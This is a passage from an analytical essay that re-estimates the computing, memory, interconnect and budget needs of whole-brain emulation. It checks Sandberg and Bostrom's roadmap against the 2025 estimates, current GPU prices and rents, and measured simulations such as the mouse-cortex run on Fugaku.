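| Spiking, work only when spikes arrive (5 × 10^16) | 100,000 | 750 | 28,000 | 600 |
| Spiking, as printed (10^18) | 100,000 | 15,000 | 28,000 | 12,500 |
| Spiking, factors multiplied correctly (10^19) | 100,000 | 150,000 | 28,000 | 125,000 |
| Spiking, peak speed suggested by measured runs (10^20) | 100,000 | 1.5 million | 28,000 | 1.25 million |
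| Electrophysiology (10^22) | 125,000 | 150 million | 35,000 | 125 million |

At the spiking level, the FLOPS figure determines whether memory or processing speed sets the size of the machine. Memory sets it at the roadmap's printed figure of 10^18, but correcting the multiplication error in the roadmap makes processing speed the limit.

The top row follows a suggestion by Zanichelli and colleagues that programs can be event-driven, computing a synapse only when a spike reaches it. The roadmap's count updates every synapse a thousand times a second, but a typical synapse receives only a few spikes in that time. At five spikes a second and ten operations per spike, 10^15 synapses need 5 × 10^16 FLOPS. Event-driven programs save no memory, because the machine still has to store every synapse. They therefore support the view that memory is the limit, since the machine would need 28,000 chips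 to store the synapses but only about 600 to do the arithmetic.

The measured runs suggest that the price of memory does not set the date, because data movement limits speed. Memory capacity determined how many GPUs the Fudan University simulation needed, but memory access and communication between the GPUs kept it far slower than real time. To reach real time, a team could spread the same model over many more chips, leaving most of their memory empty.

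Memory bandwidth need not be the obstacle. At three spikes a second and eight bytes per synapse, simulating a whole brain requires reading 24 petabytes of synapse data a second. The 100,000 H100s that could hold this data can together read 330 petabytes a second, about 14 times the required rate, although scattered reads reach only part of that peak.

Traffic between chips is a tighter constraint. If the wiring were random and the model ran on 28,000 chips, each neuron's 10,000 targets would lie on about 8,400 different chips. At three spikes a second per neuron and four bytes per message, every chip would have to send about 300 gigabytes a second, several times what a fast network connection between servers carries. Real wiring is mostly local, which lowers the figure, but interconnect is also the slowest of the three to improve. The evidence here favours Zanichelli and colleagues, more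 clearly on interconnect than on capacity.

The electrophysiology result is much more secure. The roadmap's count of one byte per state variable leaves out the wiring. With four bytes per variable and four more per synapse for the address, the total rises from 10,000 to 44,000 terabytes. Holding that takes about 150,000 Blackwell Ultras, a tiny fraction of the 125 million needed for speed. Bandwidth comes closer to being the limit, because the program has to read and write every compartment 10,000 times a second. That would take the memory bandwidth of about 60 million H100s, while the arithmetic needs 150 million.

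The roadmap's estimates contain one apparent exception. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and quote the roadmap's storage range, which goes up to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. That figure looks like another error. It is for a model with 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, which comes to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14,000 terabytes. The printed figure is too large by a factor of 10^11, the number of neurons, so someone probably counted them twice. The corrected figure is close to the roadmap's own 10,000 terabytes for this level.

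### What running slowly saves

A slower emulation needs fewer processors but just as much memory, so slowing it down reduces the hardware needed only until the machine has just enough chips to hold the model.

On Blackwell Ultra, an emulation at the electrophysiology level reaches the point where memory sets the number of chips when it runs 3,600 times slower than real time. The machine would then have 35,000 chips instead of 125 million and would cost about $1.5 billion. Each emulated second would take an hour, and an emulated day would take almost ten years. Comparing a few seconds of the emulation's activity with recordings from real brains could still be enough to show that the model works. At the spiking level, with event-driven programs, slowing down saves almost no chips, because memory already determines how many are needed.

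### What compression, cheaper memory and formulas can do

The Fudan team's GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, so their model used at most 4.7 bytes per synapse. The roadmap's figure is eight bytes, but the Fudan model left out delays and learning.

A synapse's weight is easier to compress than the address of its target neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom cite models of associative memory that store slightly less than one bit per synapse, and a fit to one type of neuron, the Purkinje cell, that gives a quarter of a bit. Numbering 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits per address, already more than the roadmap's four bytes. But the order of a neuron's targets carries no information, so a program can sort them by number and store only the gaps between successive numbers. For 10,000 targets scattered at random across the brain, the shortest possible list takes about 25 bits per target. If all the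 targets were among the nearest million neurons, it would take about 8 bits per target.

With a 4-bit weight added, a synapse takes 1.5 to 3.6 bytes, between a fifth and a half of the roadmap's figure. At the rate of a tenfold fall in price every 14 years, that saving equals five to ten years of falling prices. A working program would save less, because the processor has to unpack the list at every spike and a model that learns has to change the list as it runs.

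Cheaper kinds of memory are slower. At August retail prices, 8,000 terabytes of ordinary DRAM would cost $95 million, less than a tenth of the cost on accelerators. If each server held 1.5 terabytes and read half a terabyte a second, 5,300 servers would hold the model and run it at best nine times slower than real time. That speed is tolerable for a first emulation, so ordinary memory is the cheapest realistic way to hold one.

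Flash drives are a much worse fit. At 30 terabytes each, about 270 drives would hold the whole model. But a fast drive reads about 14 gigabytes a second, so supplying 24 petabytes a second would take 1.7 million of them. With only 270 drives, each simulated second would take nearly two hours. Flash also wears out after thousands of rewrites, so it is better for storing fixed wiring than synapses that change. The shortage affects flash too, and Evertiq reports that contract prices are expected to rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026.

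Some of the fastest simulations avoid nearly all the storage by regenerating connections from a formula, but this method can't reproduce a particular person's brain. The formula starts from a short random seed. A 100-byte seed holds 800 bits, so it can produce at most 2^800 different networks, while specifying one person's wiring takes something like 10^16 bits. The generated network may have the right number of connections between each pair of cell types, but its individual synapses would not match the person's, which presumably hold their memories.

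A formula that predicted some of the real wiring from the cells' positions and types could still reduce the storage needed, because the machine would have to store only the exceptions. The reduction depends on how predictable human wiring is, which nobody will be able to measure for a whole brain until someone has scanned one.

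## How much spending do the projections assume?

Each tenfold increase in the budget brings the hardware date forward by one decade time, the time it takes the price of computing to fall tenfold. A budget of $1 billion instead of $1 million therefore makes the date three decade times earlier. That is 17 years if the AI price trend carries over fully to brain simulation, and 42 years at the slow end of the estimates for the spiking level.

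A projection of the first demonstration should assume the most that a government or company would spend on one project, while a projection of when emulations will compete with human workers should assume a budget based on what those workers earn. The best-known projections mix these two budgets.

### First demonstration or cheap worker

The roadmap's main tables assume spending of $1 million. Sandberg later described that sum as roughly the point where an emulation becomes competitive with a human being, so the roadmap's headline dates estimate when emulations could compete with workers. Sandberg and Bostrom also adjust the dates for a "Manhattan project" that spends $1 billion, to estimate when a first demonstration would be possible. The actual Manhattan Project cost more, about $2 billion in 1940s dollars or over $20 billion in 2007 dollars.

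Sandberg's 2014 model draws a budget at random between $1 million and $1 billion, uniformly in its logarithm. A third of the draws fall below $10 million, a third between $10 million and $100 million, and a third above that, with a median of about $32 million. The range is a guess at the budget of whichever project comes first. It alone spreads the hardware dates over the time computing prices take to fall a thousandfold. Sandberg lists actual research funding and its trend among the things a better model would include.

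The third approach compares the hourly cost of hardware with wages. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, asked when hardware with the brain's computing power would cost $100 an hour, about what a well-paid human costs. Her question was about AI in general, but she took her requirements from the roadmap, so the calculation applies equally to emulation. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) converts $100 an hour into a purchase price of $2.6 million, assuming the machine runs continuously for three years. On the same basis, the roadmap's $1 million budget (about $1.55 million today) comes to $59 an hour, so the two budgets are close.

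| Projection | Spending | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, main dates | $1 million | Competition with workers |
| Roadmap, "Manhattan project" | $1 billion | First demonstration |
| Sandberg's 2014 model | $1 million to $1 billion, at random | First demonstration, by a project of unknown size |
| Grace | $100 an hour | Competition with workers |

Forecasters even disagree about how cheap a machine must be to compete with human workers. Hans Moravec thought that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, because owners of a machine worth tens of millions would use it for problems that no human can solve. Grace replied that a $1,000 brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost $0.16 an hour and could earn several hundred times more. She put the threshold at $1 million, the rough value of a three-year machine that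 replaces a worker paid $50 an hour. That assumes the machine works around the clock, and at 40 hours a week it would earn only about $310,000. Grace's argument is still the better one, since a buyer compares the machine with the wage it saves, and nobody has to use the most expensive computers for the job. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, or three tenfold falls in hardware prices. Grace estimated that this would take a bit over a decade, but it would now take at least 17 years.

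### The roadmap's subtractions for $1 billion

For a billion-dollar project, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 14.4 years from the memory dates, 19.1 from the commodity computer dates and 11.1 from the supercomputer dates. Each figure is three times the number of years a tenfold improvement takes (4.8 for memory, 6.36 for commodity computers and 3.7 for supercomputers), because $1 billion is $1 million multiplied by ten three times.

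The last subtraction, 11.1 years, is too large for the printed dates, which already assume $100 million. Raising the budget to $1 billion brings those dates forward by only 3.7 years. Subtracting 11.1 years from the printed spiking date of 2019 gives 2008, when $1 billion at Roadrunner's price would have bought about 10^16 FLOPS, a hundredth of the requirement. The table applies the subtractions to the recomputed $1 million dates.

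| Level | Commodity, $1 million | Commodity, $1 billion | Supercomputer, $1 million | Supercomputer, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 2042 | 2023 | 2026 | 2015 |
| Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2049 | 2041 | 2030 |
| Metabolome | 2087 | 2068 | 2052 | 2041 |

The first row can now be checked against real machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of Frontier and El Capitan at $600 million each in 2025 dollars, or about $390 million in 2007 dollars. Frontier passed 10^18 FLOPS, the printed spiking requirement, on Linpack in May 2022. It did so for less than half of the "Manhattan project" budget, a year before the commodity date and seven years after the supercomputer date.

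These prices also give a trend in performance per dollar, which the TOP500 list lacks. Linpack FLOPS per inflation-adjusted dollar rose about 280-fold from Roadrunner to Frontier and about 440-fold from Roadrunner to El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024. Those gains equal a tenfold improvement every 5.7 and 6.2 years, respectively. This trend rests on only three machines, and published contract prices don't all cover the same things, but both figures are close to the roadmap's 6.4 years for commodity computers and well above its 3.7 years for supercomputers.

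### Renting a brain by the hour

Grace estimated that one FLOPS of capacity cost about $10^-13 an hour in 2015. At that price, the computing power the roadmap requires would cost $100,000 an hour for the spiking level, $1 billion for the electrophysiology level and $1 trillion for the metabolome level. Getting these down to $100 an hour would take three, seven and ten tenfold drops in price. She assumed one such drop every four years, which gives waits of 12, 28 and 40 years.

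AI Impacts soon revised the rate. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, and that the four-year figure applied to the previous 25 years. The last column repeats Grace's calculation at the slower rate.

| Level | Cost per hour, 2015 | $100 an hour, Grace's rate | $100 an hour, slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
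| Spiking | $100,000 | 2027 | 2045–2063 |
| Electrophysiology | $1 billion | 2043 | 2085–2127 |
| Metabolome | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2115–2175 |

Rental prices can now test the first of her dates, late 2026, when the spiking level should cost about $130 an hour. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 an hour for an H100 in transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $10.85 for the newer Blackwell Ultra (B300).

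| Chip and arithmetic | Chips for 10^18 FLOPS | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 32-bit | 15,000 | $41,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 32-bit | 12,500 | $136,000 |
| H100, 16-bit matrix | 1,010 | $2,800 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 16-bit matrix | 400 | $4,300 |

The lowest rental price for 32-bit arithmetic, which brain models mostly need, is about 300 times the price on Grace's trend. On the newest chip, the 32-bit price is higher than her starting figure from 2015. Even 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which suits a spiking model badly, costs 20 times the trend price. Renting enough H100s to reach about 10^20 FLOPS, the peak speed suggested by measured simulations, would cost $4.1 million an hour.

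Part of the gap comes from comparing rent with a purchase price. Grace's figure spreads the price of cheap hardware over about three years, while a rental firm also charges for servers, power, staff and profit. Gaming cards are a fairer comparison. Enough RTX 4090s for 10^18 FLOPS, at their launch price spread over three years, would cost $730 an hour, between five and six times the price on her trend. Her starting price was also at the expensive end of the range AI Impacts found two years later, when a dollar bought between 0.3 and 30 gigaflops.

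Scarcity accounts for some of the rest. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that the H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August. Two accounts of the same data from the firm Ornn give different figures for the rise from January to October, 35% in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and 54% in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers before late 2025 expected H100 rents to fall considerably.

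Pricing communication instead of arithmetic gives a similar starting point. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* measures communication in traversed edges per second, which is how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data. In 2015, hardware that matched the brain on this measure cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, including energy, a range that contains Grace's $100,000. AI Impacts assumed that this price would also fall tenfold every four years, but only by analogy with FLOPS. Links between chips have improved much more slowly.

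### Budgets that grow

All these projections hold the budget fixed while the price falls. Suppose instead that the budget grows tenfold every S years. After t years it is B × 10^(t/S), and the emulation becomes affordable when:

B × 10^(t/S) × P × 10^(t/D) = C

Solving for t gives:

t = log10(C / (B × P)) / (1/D + 1/S)

If price-performance grows tenfold every D years and spending grows tenfold every S years, the computing power a project can buy grows by 1/D + 1/S factors of ten each year. For example, if a machine costs a thousand times the budget and D and S are both five, the wait is 7.5 years, compared with 15 if spending stays constant.

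Pilz and colleagues provide the data to split real growth this way. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. Peak 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, while hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation. Speed per dollar therefore grew 1.32-fold a year, or tenfold every 8.4 years. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for about 70% of the growth in speed and cheaper computing for about 30%. The number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year, so the cost per chip, including its share of the servers and network, rose by about 19% a year.

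The data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost. But the split is consistent with Rahman's figure of 30% a year for leading GPUs, which is based on server prices.

The table shows how long affordable computing power takes to grow tenfold at different rates of budget growth. The first column of results assumes the full AI chip trend, and the second assumes the slower rate that seems likely for spiking models.

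| Growth in the budget | Price-performance tenfold in 5.8 years | Price-performance tenfold in 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 years | 13 years |
| 3% a year, like an economy | 5.4 years | 11.1 years |
| 20% a year, like the top public supercomputers from Summit to El Capitan | 4.0 years | 6.4 years |
| 90% a year, like the top AI supercomputers | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |

The slower the hardware improves, the more the budget's growth matters.

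The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the roadmap workshop, raised this point against Sandberg's model on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He objected mainly to the floor the model puts under the cost of computing, but added that a project budget that never grows implies an end to economic growth. Sandberg's budget range is the same in 2100 as in 2014. If the $1 billion ceiling grew 3% a year, it would reach $4.4 billion by 2064, the model's median arrival date. That would bring a hardware date forward by 0.64 of the time price-performance takes to improve tenfold, or four to eight years. The effect is larger for later dates. If price-performance stopped improving, a fixed budget ten times too small would never be enough, while one that grew 3% a year would be enough after 78 years.

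Spending can't keep growing at the AI rate for nearly that long. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate the cost of the leading machine to $200 billion in 2030. At the same pace, it would reach $5 trillion in 2035 and roughly the world's current annual output in 2040. A long-range forecast should therefore treat the AI boom as a one-time jump in possible budgets and assume they grow with the economy afterwards.

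### What real projects have cost

| Project | Cost |
|---|---|
| Summit, Oak Ridge (2018) | $200 million |
| Frontier (2022) and El Capitan (2024) | $600 million each |
| Meta's largest listed AI cluster (2024) | $900 million |
| Colossus, xAI (March 2025) | $7 billion |
| Human Brain Project, European Union (2013–2023) | about €600 million over ten years |
| BRAIN Initiative, US National Institutes of Health | about $680 million in 2023, $320 million in 2025 |

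The machine costs come from Pilz and colleagues and are in 2025 dollars. A budget of $1 million would buy less than 1% of any machine in the table. The roadmap's $1 billion is worth about $1.55 billion today, which is two and a half times the cost of the most expensive public supercomputers and less than a quarter of the cost of Colossus.

The cost of a demonstration depends on how fast it has to run. A real-time spiking model at the measured 10^20 FLOPS needs about 1.5 million H100s, which would cost $67 billion with servers and networking. Gaming cards with the same peak speed would cost about $1.9 billion at launch prices, but they lack the links to work as one machine. Even that price exceeds the "Manhattan project" budget. The cheaper option with data-centre chips is to buy only enough to hold the model in memory. A working cluster of 28,000 Blackwell Ultras would do this for about $2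 billion, but it would run the model about 45 times slower than real time.

A neuroscience programme of the present kind couldn't pay for a two-billion-dollar machine. The machine would cost more than six times the BRAIN Initiative's 2025 budget, all of which already goes to other research. The Human Brain Project began with the aim of simulating a human brain, but its whole budget, spread over a decade and more than a hundred institutions, would have covered only about a third of the cost.

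A government could pay for emulation if it funded it as it funds its largest scientific instruments. But Pilz and colleagues found that the public share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025.

AI companies have much more money. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Elon Musk said in 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle behind such sums, in which investment produces better AI, which attracts users and then more investment. An emulation that costs thousands of times a human wage would earn almost nothing, so it could not start that cycle. Investors might still pay early if they expected the price to keep falling, since one working emulation could be copied without limit. For a first demonstration, $1 billion to $10 billion seems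 a reasonable assumption today. Only investors betting on falling prices, or a national programme, would spend more.

### Sharing or renting the machine

Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation project would very likely have a TOP500 machine available, partly because neuroscientists had already used several of the top ones. They also thought other projects could share the cost. If a project needs a tenth of a machine's working life, it pays a tenth of the price, and its projected date becomes earlier by one decade time, the time it takes the price of computing to fall tenfold.

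At the October transaction price, renting 15,000 H100s costs about $1 million a day, while buying them would cost $390 million. A $1 million project could therefore rent enough hardware to meet the roadmap's printed spiking requirement for one day in 2026, long before it could afford to buy it. The budget for a demonstration has to cover the hourly cost multiplied by the hours of running time, so a forecaster also needs to say how long the emulation must run. Renting makes no difference if the emulation is meant to compete with human workers, because it would need the hardware all the time.

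However, nobody can simply order that much capacity. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand AI chips, even briefly, can be prohibitively expensive for academic researchers. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. Buyers without long contracts also pay more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 to $4.50 an hour from October, 64% above the transaction index.

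### What the purchase price leaves out

The roadmap and Sandberg's model count only the price of the computer. Pilz and colleagues' method shows how much that omits. They multiply the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network between servers and by 0.85 for a bulk discount. They also cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for the building and its power and cooling equipment. Colossus needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. For one H100 over three years, with electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, this gives:

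| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chip | $26,000 |
| Server and network, after the discount | $18,600 |
| Share of the building | $17,600 |
| Electricity | $3,900 |
| Total | $66,100 |

The chip is only 40% of the total cost. Spread over three years, the total comes to $2.52 an hour, close to the market rent of $2.74, so the estimate is probably about right, although a building outlasts its first set of chips. Counting the total instead of the chip alone delays a projected hardware date by 0.4 of the time price-performance takes to improve tenfold, or two to five years. Discounts might let a national laboratory avoid some of that delay. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that Oak Ridge paid close to half price for Summit's GPUs.

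The assumed sum doesn't include staff or scanning. Sandberg and Bostrom name computing power and funding for large automated scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold back large-scale simulations. Sandberg's model puts no budget limit on scanning, so a project that also had to pay for it would have less than the assumed sum to spend on computers.

Electricity matters little for a short demonstration but a great deal if emulations are to compete with workers. The 15,000 H100s that reach 10^18 FLOPS at 32 bits draw about 22 megawatts, which costs $2,250 an hour. Even with free hardware, an emulation at that level would cost 22 times a $100 hourly wage. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the electricity cost would fall to the wage in about eleven years. At the slower rate of the TOP500's most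 efficient machines, it would take about eighteen. For the measured 10^20 FLOPS, the two rates give 26 and 44 years. Sandberg's model ignores energy costs, although his simulation suggests that some emulations would need more electricity than the world currently produces.

DeBenedictis included running costs in a 2004 study of the limits of existing chip technology, and estimated that it could reach 5 to 8 teraflops for each dollar spent per year. At that price, the 10^18 FLOPS printed for the spiking level would cost $14 to $23 an hour, well below a professional's wage. The electrophysiology level would cost $140,000 to $230,000 an hour. A government could fund an emulation that needed that much detail, but it would be too expensive to use as a cheap worker.

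## How far do the dates move with the level of detail required?

In the roadmap's column for ordinary computers, a $1 million machine can first run a model of neuron populations in 2023 and a model of single molecules in 2201. No other input moves the date that far. The computing requirement rises from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOPS between the two models, and the column's dates imply that the computing power $1 million buys grows tenfold about every 6.4 years.

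Each level of detail needs 1,000 or 10,000 times as much computing as the one before it. A tenfold fall in the price of computing for brain models now takes longer than the five years that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. It takes 5.8 years if the models benefit from the whole price trend of AI chips, and about 13 if they benefit only as much as seems likely for spiking models. The metabolome level needs ten million times as much computing as the spiking level, so its date would be 41 years later at the AI rate and 91 years later at the slower one.

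For spiking models alone, estimates of the computation required differ by a factor of 100,000, which moves the projected date by 29 to 65 years. A 1996 estimate listed in the roadmap runs from 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, because it allows each neuron 100 to 10,000 synapses and 100 to 1,000 updates a second. Measured simulations suggest a higher figure of 10^20 FLOPS.

### Where the extra factors of ten come from

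The roadmap's own factors show what grows at each step.

| Step | Things tracked | Operations each | Updates per second | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking to electrophysiology | same | × 100 | × 10 | × 10^3 |
| Electrophysiology to metabolome | × 10^3 | same | same | × 10^3 |
| Metabolome to location of protein complexes | × 10^3 | same | × 100 | × 10^5 |
| Location of complexes to single molecules | × 10^4 | same | × 10^9 | × 10^13 |

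The first step up from the spiking level is a factor of 10^3 here, not the 10^4 between the roadmap's printed totals, because the printed spiking total is a tenth of the product of its factors. Half of the 24 orders of magnitude between the spiking level and single molecules come from shorter time steps, as the single-molecule model updates every molecule 10^15 times a second.

Nobody proposes to simulate a whole brain atom by atom. Zanichelli and colleagues report that atomic simulations usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best, while an ion channel often takes milliseconds or longer to open or close. They consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even a single neuron this way for a useful length of time, but they expect such simulations to supply numbers for coarser models. The 2201 date is therefore not a serious candidate, and the real uncertainty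 is between the dates for the spiking and metabolome levels.

### Dates and costs at current prices

The next two tables are original arithmetic, not a published forecast. They use today's dollars and the prices and growth rates from the earlier sections:

- Processing starts from an H100 at $44,600, including its share of the server and network, which gives 1.5 × 10^9 FLOPS per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic.
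- In the fast case, FLOPS per dollar grow tenfold every 5.8 years. In the slow case they take 13 years.
- Memory means ordinary DRAM. In the fast case its price returns to the August 2025 level and falls tenfold every 14 years from that date. In the slow case it falls tenfold every 18.5 years from the August 2026 price.

| Level | FLOPS | Processors today | Memory (terabytes) | Memory today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
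| Spiking, as printed | 10^18 | $670 million | 8,000 | $95 million |
| Spiking, from measured runs | 10^20 | $67 billion | 8,000 | $95 million |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | $6.7 trillion | 10,000 | $118 million |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | $6.7 quadrillion | 10^6 | $12 billion |

The processors for the electrophysiology level would cost about a thousand times as much as xAI's Colossus. Those for the metabolome level would cost more than fifty times what the world economy produces in a year.

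As an example of the date calculation, take the electrophysiology level with $1 billion:

1. An H100 performs 6.7 × 10^13 FLOPS, so 10^22 FLOPS takes 150 million of them.
2. At $44,600 each, they cost $6.7 trillion.
3. That is 6,700 times the budget, or 3.82 factors of ten.
4. At 5.8 years each, the wait is 22 years from late 2026, which leads to 2049. At 13 years each, it is 50 years, which leads to 2077.

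In the table, the first year in each range is the fast case and the second is the slow case.

| Level and resource | $1 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, as printed: processing | 2043–2064 | now | now |
| Spiking, from measured runs: processing | 2055–2090 | 2037–2051 | now |
| Spiking: memory | 2045–2063 | now | now |
| Electrophysiology: processing | 2066–2116 | 2049–2077 | 2037–2051 |
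| Electrophysiology: memory | 2047–2065 | now | now |
| Metabolome: processing | 2084–2155 | 2066–2116 | 2055–2090 |
| Metabolome: memory | 2075–2102 | 2033–2046 | now |

With $1 million, memory and processing for the printed spiking requirement become affordable at almost the same time. In every other case in the table, processing either becomes affordable later than memory or is already affordable.

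More detail also makes the date more sensitive to the growth rate. With $1 million, the fast and slow cases are 21 years apart for the printed spiking requirement, 50 at the electrophysiology level and 71 at the metabolome level. The slow case is probably too slow for electrophysiology, which depends more on arithmetic. At a tenfold gain every seven years, the rate for 32-bit arithmetic on machine-learning chips up to 2023, $1 billion would buy the hardware for that level in about 2054.

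If a more detailed level needs more computing, the budget must grow by the same factor to keep the same date. A $100 billion project reaches the electrophysiology level in the same year that a $1 billion project reaches the spiking level, if the spiking level's requirement is estimated from measured runs. Meeting the roadmap's mid-century date, which assumed a $1 million budget, now takes about $1 billion even in the fast case.

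### Why the 2025 estimate is a thousand times lower

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a much smaller computer is needed, although one of their two models uses the same Hodgkin–Huxley equations as the electrophysiology level. Their simpler model uses basic spiking neurons, in which each incoming spike produces a pulse of current that rises and fades. Their more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Both models recalculate every neuron and synapse at each time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds.

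Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, that emulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOPS and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes, and a mouse brain 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOPS and 1 to 2 terabytes. The full report assumes 16-bit arithmetic.

It gives reference machines instead of a price for an emulation. A typical leading supercomputer costs $600 million, and the first 100,000 H100s of Colossus could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOPS at 16 bits. At the H100 price used above, the human figures work out as follows:

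| Requirement | H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOPS at 16 bits | 10,000 | $450 million |
| 1 petabyte of memory | 12,500 | $560 million |
| 3 petabytes of memory | 37,500 | $1.7 billion |

Schons gives a similar number in *Building Brains on a Computer*: about 20,000 GPUs for a human brain with the simplest possible neurons, and 20 for a mouse brain. He adds that moving data would still slow the human simulation down.

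A real-time human model would cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion using the 2025 figures and $6.7 trillion using the roadmap's. Three differences explain most of the gap.

The largest factor is the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 in total, or about 10,000 per neuron. Five per neuron gives 4.3 × 10^11, which is 2,300 times fewer. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are normally taken to require 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, so simulating this smaller number needs only 5 × 10^17 FLOPS.

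With so few compartments, synapses take most of the computing. The summary gives the mouse brain about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, or about 2.2 × 10^11 synapses in total. If each one is updated 10,000 times a second, the stated FLOPS allow two to five operations per update. If a human synapse needs the same amount of computing, 10^19 FLOPS covers 2 to 4 × 10^14 synapses, well short of the roadmap's 10^15.

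The last difference is numerical precision. An H100 performs about 15 times as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 32, so the same FLOPS figure costs about a fifteenth as much at 16 bits. But the 16-bit speed depends on the chip's matrix units, which are poorly suited to spiking simulations.

Zanichelli and colleagues call the estimates simplified and list the omissions. Neither model includes glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulation (slow chemical signals that alter how neurons respond) or long-term learning, so neither could form new memories. The estimates are also based only on the number of operations in the equations, without allowing for how efficiently a machine performs them. Measured runs suggest that a spiking model needs 1.5 million H100s to run in real time, 150 times as many as the estimates imply.

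Disagreement about how many compartments to model per neuron shifts the dates more than disagreement about hardware prices does. A budget of $1 billion is already close to enough for the hardware at five compartments per neuron, but it would not be enough at 10,000 until sometime between 2049 and 2077.

### Checking the electrophysiology figure on Fugaku

The best test of the roadmap's 10^22 FLOPS is a 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications led the team. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, it captures ion flows and membrane voltage within the compartments of each neuron in a brain at rest. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each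 neuron has hundreds of compartments. The full-scale run took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes (separate computers) and reached an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOPS. Assuming both figures describe the same run, each simulated second took 32 × 7.31 × 10^15, or 2.3 × 10^17, operations.

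The simulation achieved 2% of the speed available on the nodes it used. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) gives Fugaku 158,976 nodes and more than 4 × 10^17 FLOPS in total, so the nodes in use had about 3.7 × 10^17 FLOPS. To simulate the mouse cortex in real time at the same efficiency, a machine would need 32 times the combined speed of those nodes, or 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPS.

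The table scales both numbers to a human brain.

| Scaled by | Scaling factor | FLOPS the model performs | FLOPS the machine needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the cortex (16 billion) | 1,800 | 4 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| All neurons (86 billion) | 9,600 | 2 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Synapses (10^15) | 38,000 | 9 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^23 |

The Fugaku simulation's operations, scaled to a whole brain by neurons or by synapses, are within a factor of five of the roadmap's 2008 estimate of 10^22 FLOPS. The agreement is good but partly lucky, because two differences largely cancel. If "hundreds" means 300 compartments, the Fugaku model had about thirty times fewer per neuron than the roadmap assumes, but each compartment took about 9 × 10^7 operations a second, against the roadmap's 10^7. A model with 10,000 compartments per neuron and as many operations per compartment as Fugaku's would need 7 ×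 10^22 FLOPS.

Neither way of scaling is exact. Most human neurons outside the cortex are granule cells in the cerebellum, which need far fewer compartments than a cortical neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom list a simulation from 2000 that gave each granule cell one compartment and each Purkinje cell, the cerebellum's large output neuron, 4,500. Counting every neuron equally therefore overstates the computation needed. But it also leaves out some computation, because the mouse model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, a quarter of the roadmap's human average.

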